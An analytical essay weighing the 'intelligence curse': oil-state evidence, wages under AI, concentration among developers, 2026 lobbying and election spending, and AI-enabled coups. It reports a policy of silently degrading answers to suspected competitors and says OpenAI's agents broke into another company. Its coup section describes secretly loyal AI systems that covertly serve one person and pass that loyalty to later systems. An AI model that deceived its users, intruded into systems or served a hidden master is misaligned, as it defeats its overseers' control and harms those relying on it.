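Oil states are the closest thing to a test of the intelligence curse, because their rulers can get rich without many productive citizens. Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about whether the resource curse exists.

Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner, in *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (1995), found that economies that relied heavily on natural resource exports around 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries and found that the more a country depended on oil exports, the less democratic it tended to be. One of his explanations was that rulers with oil money don't need to tax people heavily, and lightly taxed people demand less in return. This explanation is very close to Drago and Laine's argument.

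But dependence on oil can be a result of economic failure as well as a cause. Suppose two countries each produce $10 billion of oil, but the first also produces $90 billion of other things and the second $10 billion. Oil is 10% of the first economy and 50% of the second, so it looks as if oil harmed the second, even if war ruined its other industries. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte made this criticism in *The Resource Curse Revisited and Revised* (2008). When they measured how much resource wealth countries had in the ground, instead of how much they depended on it, they found no resource curse.

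In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed the same countries over time, some from 1800, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on natural resources. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect of oil depended on the period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil. Many governments then nationalised their oil industries, and after that, dictatorships with a lot of oil were less likely to become democracies.

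These studies give moderate support to the claim that oil money helps existing dictators survive when it goes directly to them. Drago and Laine need a broader claim than that, and the evidence that oil money ruins democracies is weak. They themselves cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

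The reply by Andersen and Ross is also a problem for people who want public ownership of AGI. A government that owned the developers would get its money as an oil state does, without having to ask taxpayers for it.

Dictatorships also differ a great deal in how much their people benefit from resource income. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010, and the president's small circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend more on welfare when they fear being overthrown. Oman's sultan faced a rebellion in the south when he took power in 1970.

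Drago and Laine doubt that a ruler's fear of revolt would protect people if the ruler had AGI, because the ruler could spot rebels early and might have drones to defeat them. A ruler who spends money on people only out of fear can also stop when the fear passes.

The Gulf monarchies are a harder case for the view that people lose bargaining power when their work is not needed. About nine in ten people living in Qatar are foreigners, and they do most of the work. They have little bargaining power because they can't vote and can lose the right to stay if they lose their jobs. Qatari citizens have high incomes largely because they are citizens, although the economy depends much less on their labour. But there are only a few hundred thousand of them, so pleasing them costs the state little, and they can't vote their ruler out.

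### Why Norway escaped

Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and is now one of the richest and best-governed countries in the world. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine attribute this to good government. They quote Steinar Holden, an economist who advised Norway's finance ministry, as noting that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905. It had a capable, largely uncorrupt civil service, working courts and a press that watched the government. Voters could therefore decide what to do with the money before any group could capture it.

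Norway's example is encouraging because many of the countries closest to building or using AGI are also established democracies. But most Norwegians kept working outside the oil industry, so they could still strike, and the government needed their taxes as well as the oil revenue. Norway therefore shows that voters can keep control of a huge new source of income while they also have economic bargaining power, but not whether their votes alone would have been enough.

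Unlike oil, AGI would also do people's work as well as bring in money. It would do a baker's accounts and, with good enough robots, bake the bread. Drago and Laine add that oil runs out, so oil states have a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. These differences make AGI look worse than oil. But part of the resource curse comes from sharp swings in oil prices, which leave governments with debts, and nobody has shown that income from AGI would do the same. AGI would also make many goods cheaper for people who could still afford them.

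### Why someone might hire the worse worker

All of this assumes that people's work would lose most of its value, which the economist and blogger Noah Smith disputes. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but he still thinks most people could have good jobs because of *comparative advantage*. A person has a comparative advantage in whatever they do best relative to the other things they could do, even if somebody else does all of it better. Smith gives the example of a venture capitalist who hires a secretary even though he types faster than the secretary does, because typing would take time away from making deals.

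The same reasoning applies to machines if there aren't enough of them. Suppose a person writes one report an hour and an hour of compute writes four. If compute costs $2 an hour, each report costs 50 cents, so the person's hour is worth at most 50 cents. Now suppose compute is scarce, and a drug company would pay $200 for the hour. Anyone who wants to use it for reports has to match that price, so each report costs $50 and the person's hour is worth up to $50. The person's hour can be worth more because compute is more expensive, even though the machine is still four times as productive.

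In general, the most an employer will pay for an hour of the person's work is the price of an hour of compute divided by the number of hours the person would need to do what compute does in that hour. The table shows what happens if compute also gets better at writing reports.

| Price of an hour of compute | Highest hourly wage if compute writes 4 reports an hour | Highest hourly wage if it writes 40 |
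|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| $40 | $10 | $1 |
| $200 | $50 | $5 |

These are upper limits, and competition among many people who want to write reports could push the wage lower. If people need $10 an hour to live, the wage is enough only when compute is expensive relative to what it can do.

The two sides can agree about what machines will be able to do and still disagree about how scarce compute will be. Smith thinks it will stay scarce however much companies build, because the more AI produces, the richer society becomes and the more people will pay for the best uses of AI. In his example, an AI produces $1,000 of value per appointment as a doctor, but $2,000 when used as an engineer instead. A human doctor produces only $200 but still gets the job, because the AI is worth more as an engineer.

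But the price of compute depends on the least valuable use that buyers still pay for, and the best uses may run out. If engineering can absorb only a thousand machines and companies build a million, they will use the rest for other work, including medicine. Suppose this pushes the price of an appointment with a machine down to $10. A patient who values that appointment at $1,000 gains $990 from it, but would gain only $200 from seeing the human doctor for free, so the patient would still choose the machine. Nobody knows whether new uses for AI will appear as fast as companies can make chips.

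*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a reply to Smith, objects that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that would stop being true with strong AI. The most doubtful assumption is probably that the supply of each kind of worker is limited. In the textbook example, England and Portugal trade cloth for wine, and neither country can manufacture more workers. Two other critics accept the theory but argue that it guarantees little. The forum post *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks but earn a fraction of their present wages.

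### Food, land and energy

Smith thinks that data centres competing with people for energy and land is a more serious danger than machines taking the jobs. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but motor vehicles still replaced them, because horses needed city land and human attention that people could use more profitably for something else. If the owners of AI can outbid everyone else for energy and land, food and heating may become too expensive for other people, even if their wages don't fall.

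Comparative advantage protects people only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years after publishing it because he thought many readers had missed this condition. The cost of chip factories may limit AI in this way, since it has risen much faster than the cost of energy. But he now also recommends laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

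This brings Smith closer to AGI's opponents than the title of his essay suggests. A limit on data centres would keep compute scarce, as Aguirre's caps also would. Governments would have to impose the limit, and Smith expects them to act because societies "seem not to allow" a few people to own everything while the rest die. But the societies he has in mind needed most of their people. If Drago and Laine are right that governments will lose interest in people they don't need, those people can't rely on governments to keep compute scarce for them.

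### High wages and a tiny share

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, models the long-run consequences in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that compute can do all valuable work and that the amount of compute keeps growing. He calls work *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and *supplementary* if it can. Plausibly, producing energy is bottleneck work and live theatre is supplementary. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work.

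Wages then approach the value of the compute that could replace the worker, as in the report-writing example. Labour's share of income approaches zero, which can happen without anyone taking a pay cut. Suppose people and compute each earn 100, and the amount of compute doubles every year while the price of an hour of compute stays the same. After ten years compute earns 102,400 and people still earn 100, less than a tenth of one percent of the total.

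So Smith could be right about wages while Drago and Laine were right about bargaining power. In that example, if half of all workers went on strike, national income would fall by about 0.05%, and employers could replace them at roughly the same cost. Workers might be comfortable, but even together they would have very little leverage. The government would also collect almost no tax from them, even if their wages were fair.

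There is less agreement about whether wages would stay high. Drago and Laine quote a guess by Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, that there is about a one-in-three chance of human wages falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two-in-three chance before 2125. He suggests that cheap AI workers could become so plentiful that buildings, machines or land would be scarcer than labour, and the owners of these would take most of the income. AI systems could also keep working for less than a person needs to spend on food.

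### What employment figures show so far

Drago and Laine predict that companies will first hire fewer junior staff, which saves money without the embarrassment of dismissing anyone, and then replace more senior staff as AI systems improve. Evidence from 2026 is consistent with the first step. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The first version of the study, a year earlier, had found a relative decline of 13%.

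As the title suggests, they did not find that AI was displacing workers across the economy. This agrees with the American employment figures that Thompson cited in May. A gap between two groups can widen without much overall harm if young people who would have become programmers take other jobs. AI may not explain the whole gap, either. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021, when borrowing was cheap, and cut back when interest rates rose, which would have hurt young programmers even without AI.

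Better data from 2026 couldn't settle the question, because employers can't yet buy AGI. A system that does most of a job can increase demand for the person who does the rest, and this may reverse when a later system does all of it. American banks installed cash machines from the 1970s and kept hiring tellers for decades, partly because the machines made it cheaper to open branches. The number of tellers fell sharply after customers started banking online, which someone looking at the figures in 2000 would not have expected.

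Employment is also an indirect measure of bargaining power. Drago and Laine suggest looking at where governments get their money. If taxes on companies grew from a tenth of revenue to a half while taxes on wages shrank, governments would have become more like oil states even if most people still had jobs. The labour share and evidence on whether strikes still won concessions would be useful for the same reason.

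### Whether votes could replace economic need

Retired people are the best evidence that people could keep bargaining power when their work is not needed. Few employers need retired people's work, yet governments in rich countries spend heavily on them. Carvalho reports that poverty among old people in the United States fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and that higher Social Security benefits explain the entire fall. He doubts that the government can afford these benefits forever, but he also thinks it can't abolish them because of how voters would react. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that elites would dismantle the welfare state once they no longer needed workers.

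Carvalho could answer that pensioners have unusual advantages. They paid into the system when they worked, and the people who pay for them now expect to retire one day. The owners of AGI would not expect to need a basic income, and they could spend some of their money on defeating politicians who wanted to tax them. But if AGI replaced most jobs, people without work would be a majority, which pensioners have never been. Two parties competing in a fair election would both have strong reasons to offer them something.

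Some economists think parts of the British elite extended the vote in the nineteenth century because they wanted governments to spend money on public goods, such as clean water, instead of on favours for politicians' friends. They think fear of revolution mattered much less. If they are right, some owners of AGI might support democracy for their own reasons, for instance because it protected them from other owners.

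Very rich owners might also give some of their money away. If AGI raised the world's annual output from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion, and its owners gave away 2%, everyone on earth could receive $2,500 a year. That would end extreme poverty, though it would not come close to replacing an American salary. The recipients would have no way to make the owners keep paying if they changed their minds.

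The form of redistribution therefore matters as well as the amount. A government can cut an annual benefit in a single budget, as Alaska's governor did. If everyone owned shares instead, a government would have to confiscate them, which is harder to do quietly and would alarm other shareholders. People would still need political power, because shares are safe only if courts protect them. But shares would give people a better starting position, and people could win them more easily while employers still needed workers than after AGI had replaced those workers.

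Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful than rely on benefits. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive, and eventually to give every person AI systems that serve only them. This would preserve bargaining power in the short run, but employers would want to save money by removing the person, as with tool AI. A worker's personal AI also gives the worker little to bargain with if the employer can rent an equally good one.

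Votes give people the least power when the AI companies are in another country. Americans could in principle elect a Congress that taxed American AI companies and paid everyone an income, but Kenyans can't vote in American elections. If Kenyan firms replaced their accountants with an American system, much of the money they had paid in wages in Nairobi would go to a company in California, and Kenya's government would have trouble taxing it. Carvalho notes that a company can register its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its local branches for using it, so that it reports little profit in the countries where it sells. Kenya could restrict the system to protect the accountants' jobs, but Kenyan firms would then have higher costs than their foreign competitors. Drago and Laine think rich countries would find it politically difficult to extend a basic income to foreigners, and the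 small share of national income that these countries now spend on foreign aid suggests that Drago and Laine are right.

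## Whether profits and control would gather in a few companies

The company in California would collect the Kenyan accountants' wages only if nobody else sold an equally good system. Suppose an accountant costs a firm $10,000 a year, and a system that does the same work costs $500 a year to run. A sole supplier could charge $9,000 and keep $8,500. If ten companies sold such systems, they would undercut each other until the price was close to $500, and the Kenyan firms would keep nearly all the savings. The accountants would lose their jobs either way, but with ten suppliers, no developer would get very rich by replacing them.

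The concentration of power that critics fear depends partly on how many companies can compete. Critics think the cost of training, control of chips and data centres, AI that speeds up its owner's research, and political spending will keep that number small.

### The cost of entry

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, puts the full cost of training a new leading model in the billions of dollars. Konwinski adds that universities made many of the field's breakthroughs but can hardly get access to the best systems built on those breakthroughs.

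Competition may not solve this problem. Suppose two companies each spend $5 billion training equally good models, and each task then costs one cent to run. If they compete on price until they charge only one cent per task, neither earns back its $5 billion. One will probably give up or buy the other, as American railways did after their price wars in the nineteenth century.

Copying makes it much cheaper to enter the market, because a rival can train its own model on a leading model's answers instead of starting from scratch. Graylin (2026) claims in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* that Chinese developers can profit on a tenth of American training costs, even when they give the model away. Leading developers take copying seriously. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that allowed its product to silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped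 the policy after researchers complained, but a supplier with few rivals would have less reason to respond to such complaints.

### Chips and data centres

A company also needs data centres to run its models. The AI Now Institute argues that building ever larger AI takes enormous resources, which the AI companies own and control. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, put American companies' spending on data centres in 2026 at about $750 billion. Graylin says the United States has committed over $800 billion to AI investment for the year. Both figures include plans that companies could still change, and they may not cover the same kinds of spending.

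Some companies that own data centres also own stakes in AI developers. According to Graylin, stakes in private AI companies supplied nearly 60% of Alphabet's and Amazon's income in the first quarter of 2026. Developers use some of the money these companies invest to rent computers from them. The industry is therefore more concentrated than one would expect from the number of companies.

Smaller models could weaken this control. Schneier and Sanders point out that Chinese developers are making advanced models cheaper to run, and that people can already run some models on their own computers and phones. They think the data centre boom may end like the fibre-optic cable bubble of the early 2000s. Smaller models would weaken control most in work that they can do well.

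Local opposition is less likely to help. According to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), such opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. But a company that already has data centres gains if its rivals can't build any. Schneier and Sanders also find that well-funded projects tend to get through. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has 3,000 people, voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued and got a settlement that let them build it.

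### A lead that feeds itself

A developer could also use its AI to improve its next AI, as Anthropic has told investors it must.

If research keeps accelerating, a follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader while becoming less and less able to compete. Suppose one developer is six months ahead, and its newest system doubles the speed of its research. Over the next year it does work that would have taken two years at the old speed. Its rival takes six months to reach the point where the leader started, then speeds up too, so it does eighteen months' work in all. The rival is still six months behind in time, but the gap in work has doubled from six months' worth to twelve.

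There is some evidence against a strong effect so far. Graylin notes that the top model on a leaderboard from Cursor, a programming tool, changed almost every month in 2025, which is surprising if being ahead helps a company stay ahead. But AI was doing much less of the research then.

Several things could limit the effect. A system that suggests ten times as many experiments helps little if the company has enough chips to run only a tenth of them. Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them. A developer that sells its best system speeds up its rivals' research, though it could avoid this by keeping the system to itself.

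### Why the prize might be a mirage

Graylin, a technology investor and former executive who researches the economics of AI at Stanford, thinks the first company to reach AGI will earn less than many executives and investors expect, because rivals will copy the system and prices will fall. He says they expect the company to capture something like the world's white-collar wages, about $30 trillion a year by his estimate. He expects the firms that use AI to keep the gain at first, until competition forces them to pass it on to their customers. If AI let bakeries make ten times as much bread, the price of a $4 loaf would fall towards 40 cents.

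He warns investors with the example of Cisco, which sold equipment for the internet. Cisco was right about the internet and its revenue kept growing, but its shares lost more than 85% of their value after March 2000 and did not regain their peak until December 2025.

Prices give him some support. He reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, cost 87 cents per million tokens (pieces of words) of output. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $30 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25. These are list prices for models that are not equally good, so they don't show how fast the price of a given capability is falling. Graylin says that price is falling more than tenfold a year, but the rate depends heavily on which tasks people use to judge two models equally good.

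Competitors also seem to be close behind the leading companies. Kapoor and Narayanan put open-weight models only a few months behind the best closed ones, and Graylin cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found a gap of 2.7% between American and Chinese models. On 31 May 2026, six of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch easily between models, were Chinese and open. OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to try different models, so these figures probably overstate how open the whole market is.

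Revenue fits Graylin's account less well. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $44 billion in May 2026. Graylin attributes much of this to a rush to try AI agents, and he expects demand to level off eventually, as energy use per person did in rich countries. But by the end of July Anthropic's figure had reportedly passed $65 billion. He also wrote that developers did not expect real profits for another three or four years, but Anthropic has since had two profitable quarters in a row. He was probably wrong about the timing, but he could still be right about the outcome, since Cisco was also profitable in 2000.

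Graylin's evidence about who keeps the gain is weaker. He co-wrote a Stanford study of 51 successful uses of AI in organisations. The median productivity gain was 71% where the AI worked alone and passed difficult cases to a person, and 30% where a person had to approve its work. He infers that the organisations, not the developers, kept this gain. But a gain in productivity doesn't show how they divided the money, and a developer with few rivals could raise its price once its customers depended on it.

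### Which customers would gain

Many of a developer's customers are companies. If an insurer replaces its claims department with a cheap system, the money saved on clerks' wages goes first to its shareholders. Policyholders gain later, if insurers compete on price. The richest tenth of American households own most of the shares, so profits divided among thousands of companies would still go mostly to a minority of people. Graylin's argument is therefore a good reply to the fear that a few developers will own everything, but a poor one to the fear that owners in general will gain at workers' expense.

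Graylin accepts this, and worries that dismissed workers will stop being customers. He cites *The AI Layoff Trap*, a paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, which models firms that each ignore most of the spending they destroy. Suppose a clerk spends $40,000 a year, spread evenly across a hundred firms, including her employer. If the employer dismisses her and she stops spending, it loses $400 in sales but saves her whole wage, and the other firms lose $39,600. Firms therefore automate more than is good for them as a group. In the model, a tax on automation corrects this, but a basic income doesn't. Graylin wants such a tax, with the revenue spent on retraining, a basic income and public services.

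### Low prices and concentrated control

Low prices don't prove that control is widely shared. Standard Oil controlled about nine-tenths of American oil refining in the 1880s, while kerosene got cheaper. Low prices can protect a dominant company, because they give rivals less reason to enter the market.

A Kenyan firm that paid $600 a year for an AI system to do its accounting would have a bargain. But if it had dismissed its accountants and only three companies sold such systems, those companies could decide how the firm used its system and whether to serve it at all. The owner of the newest system can also have a great deal of power while older systems cost almost nothing, if the newest system is needed to win contracts or find flaws in other people's software.

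Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, give a more general explanation. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and the people who produce it earn little. Most of its value goes to whoever has the scale and capital to exploit it. They doubt that open models would fix this, because the best closed models may stay ahead and because profiting from an open one takes capital. For example, running a million copies of an open-weight model takes a data centre, even though anyone can download it.

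Open models also depend on someone choosing to publish them. Graylin explains that Chinese companies do so partly to sell cloud services and partly because it suits their government's industrial policy. If those reasons changed, the companies couldn't withdraw the models they had already published, but they could keep the next ones private.

Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers and other producers of information to bargain collectively over its use in AI. This would give people something to withhold besides their labour. But developers have already copied much of what people have written. Licence fees might also keep out new competitors, because large companies can afford them more easily than small ones.

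### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies that are already rich can also pay to influence the rules. Two networks of political groups funded largely by people in the technology industry took opposite sides in the American elections of November 2026. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
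|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | Investor Marc Andreessen; Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | Dario Amodei of Anthropic; other advocates of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. One side spent $8.3 million against him and the other spent about $15 million for him, according to CNBC figures cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. He lost 35% to 39% even though his side spent more, but other things may have decided the race.

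Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, so its high success rate is a poor measure of what its money achieved. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found shortly before the vote that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina. It also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees objected.

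These are real limits on what companies can buy. But a company that benefits from the present rules only has to stop new ones. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto it. As NDTV Profit points out, a determined opponent can block or dilute a law much more easily than its supporters can pass one.

Companies also lobby between elections. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) notes that the companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million and attributes the difference to accounting methods. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports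 that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same months.

These sums are small for the companies involved. The two election networks together spent about $117 million, which is less than a day's revenue for Anthropic at its reported rate. Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, spent more than $445 million on the elections by himself. Developers could easily spend far more if Congress came close to passing a law that threatened their main business.

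Public opinion is probably the strongest check at present. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Schneier and Sanders would add more regulation by the states, and public financing of election campaigns so that candidates depend less on rich donors.

### Is this the main danger now?

Schneier and Sanders call the concentration of wealth and power in technology companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". They think both election networks distract voters from it. They see the argument over safety as mostly marketing, because OpenAI's allies and Anthropic both profit from the idea that their products are extraordinarily powerful.

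Schneier and Sanders don't show that the concern about safety is insincere, and OpenAI's agents did break into another company the same month their article appeared. They are more convincing about what the argument leaves out, since a voter choosing between the two networks could vote for more safety testing or less, but not for a limit on how much of the economy one developer may control. But they don't compare concentration with other dangers in detail, and their own point that AI may move onto people's phones suggests that the companies may have less control than they fear.

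*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 risks using a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. Experts judged the severity only of the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that AI might cause by 2030.

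Power centralisation came fourth, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, so the order of the top four means very little. On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as usual, and 11% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. For competition between developers, the estimate fell from about 17% to 7% with the same precautions, so the experts seem to think these would reduce that risk more than the risk from concentrated power. Asked to choose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% of the experts included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

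The 18% covers more than the chance that a few companies will take over. The category also includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and either a financial loss of more than $100 billion or "authoritarian lock-in" could count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher chances than good forecasters do. The study is better evidence of how seriously experts take concentrated power, which they rate about the same as cyberattacks, than of how likely either catastrophe is.

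Some people who build AI share the concern. Boaz Barak is a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI. In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), an essay he wrote in a personal capacity, he recalls the hobbyists of the 1970s who took computing away from large institutions by making computers small and cheap. AI is moving in the opposite direction, because developers make models more intelligent by using more computing power. Barak worries that concentration of power, in a few organisations or in the AI itself, could be the "default path", but he thinks people can still choose otherwise.

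Konwinski thinks well-intentioned decisions help concentrate control. Developers keep their best systems private partly to stop people from using them to make biological weapons or attack computers, and each such decision leaves fewer people with access. He wants a research commons, funded by public and charitable money, where scientists could work on advanced AI without joining a private company. He admits the commons could not match the largest developers' budgets, so it would give outsiders a better understanding of the technology but not much control over it.

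He also argues that open research makes technology safer because more people can find its mistakes. That is true of flaws that someone can fix, but less so of a published model that helps people make a virus, because nobody can take it back. Limiting such a model to approved users may be safer, and it would add less to the developer's power if somebody else chose the users.

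## Whether rulers could use obedient AI to escape accountability

A government that chose who could use the most capable models would add that power to the police and army it already has. But governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Many critics fear that a ruler with obedient AI would no longer need them. This fear is separate from the worry about wages and taxes, because a ruler might still need people's work but no longer their help in governing everyone else.

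### Orders that people refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Within about three hours, 190 legislators had got into the chamber and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it attributed the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

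Officials can do the same without weapons. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and part of the German army seized Berlin, but senior civil servants refused his orders, the central bank refused him money, and workers went on strike. He gave up after four days.

Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 100 people, and each has a 2% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 13%. If AI did most of the work and the order needed five people, that chance would rise to 90%.

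Soldiers don't decide independently whether to support a coup. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who studied coups in Ghana, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most soldiers try to join whichever side they expect to win, because they don't want to fight one another. A coup can therefore quickly collapse after a few units refuse to join, or succeed if everyone thinks it already has. A commander with an army of obedient machines wouldn't depend on soldiers' expectations about who would win.

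People's ability to refuse orders has stopped some coups, but it is an unreliable check on rulers because people often obey terrible orders. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told about 500 men that they were to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in Poland, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen accepted at first. The ability to refuse seems to protect a persecuted minority much less than it protects a whole country from a coup, because soldiers in a coup may doubt who will win and may have to shoot their own neighbours.

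AI would probably weaken this check in offices before it did so on the streets. A program can already draft ten thousand arrest warrants, but police officers still have to make the arrests. A ruler would need capable robots or drones as well as AGI to replace the officers.

### How someone could seize power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three things that would make it easier for a small group to seize power:

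- *Loyalty to a leader.* The head of a government, army or company could replace staff with AI systems that follow the leader's orders even when these break the law.
- *Secret loyalty.* Someone involved in training a system could make it serve them while it appeared to serve its official users. Such a system might also pass the loyalty on to later systems that it helped to build.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at planning, designing weapons or attacking computers, and get the work of thousands of experts without having to tell any experts about it.

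An obedient AI system could be secretly loyal to someone other than its user. If a developer's chief executive had tampered with the AI systems that an army used, those systems would obey the executive, not the army. Better methods of making AI follow instructions would not prevent this, and might help the executive.

All three dangers depend on how much authority institutions give to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power applies here, since an army that never let AI control weapons would be harder to take over this way. But an army that feared a faster rival might not be willing to wait for human approval.

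*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI. It argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At that speed, a president's four-year term would contain as much technological change as forty years do now. Voters, courts and legislators would have to understand each change and respond to it while others were still happening. The paper recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. It also argues that people need to agree on how to share power before the rapid change begins. This seems right, because whoever was ahead afterwards would have less reason to agree.

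The forecast is much more doubtful than the advice to spread control. The paper itself predicts slower progress wherever researchers need slow or expensive experiments, and a ruler would also need time to build robots. But spreading control would be sensible even if the century of progress took thirty years.

A government already in power may not need a coup to escape accountability. The sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes ideological, economic, military and political power, and people who have one kind often lack the others. A billionaire can't order the police to arrest a rival, and the head of an intelligence agency may be neither rich nor popular. AI could make it easier to turn one kind of power into another, because the same systems could do the work of campaigners, investors, soldiers and officials. This may happen first with persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*,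 a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A government that used such systems to win elections might never give an order that anyone would recognise as one to refuse.

### Surveillance

People who want to resist a government have to find one another first, and surveillance makes that dangerous. Surveillance used to require a great many people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 employees and at least 170,000 informers, roughly one for every sixty citizens. But that October the security forces in Leipzig let some 70,000 demonstrators march, and the government fell soon afterwards. The government had plenty of information about its opponents but could not rely on people to act on it.

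One of the best-documented modern surveillance systems is in Xinjiang, in western China. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examines an app that police there used to collect information about residents and investigate those the system flagged as suspicious. It flagged people for reasons such as using too much electricity, rarely talking to neighbours and avoiding the front door. But the system still needed a lot of labour, because officials had to enter much of the information by hand and visit people's homes. More capable AI could do much of the reading and matching, though not the visits.

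Some evidence also suggests that this kind of surveillance works. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. Places that had bought more later had fewer protests, even in weather that usually brings protesters out. This shows that AI can help an existing dictatorship stay in power, but not that it would turn a democracy into one.

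### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The dispute that cost Anthropic its government contracts was partly about surveillance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that both sides accept. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

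That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people autonomously, and that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address.

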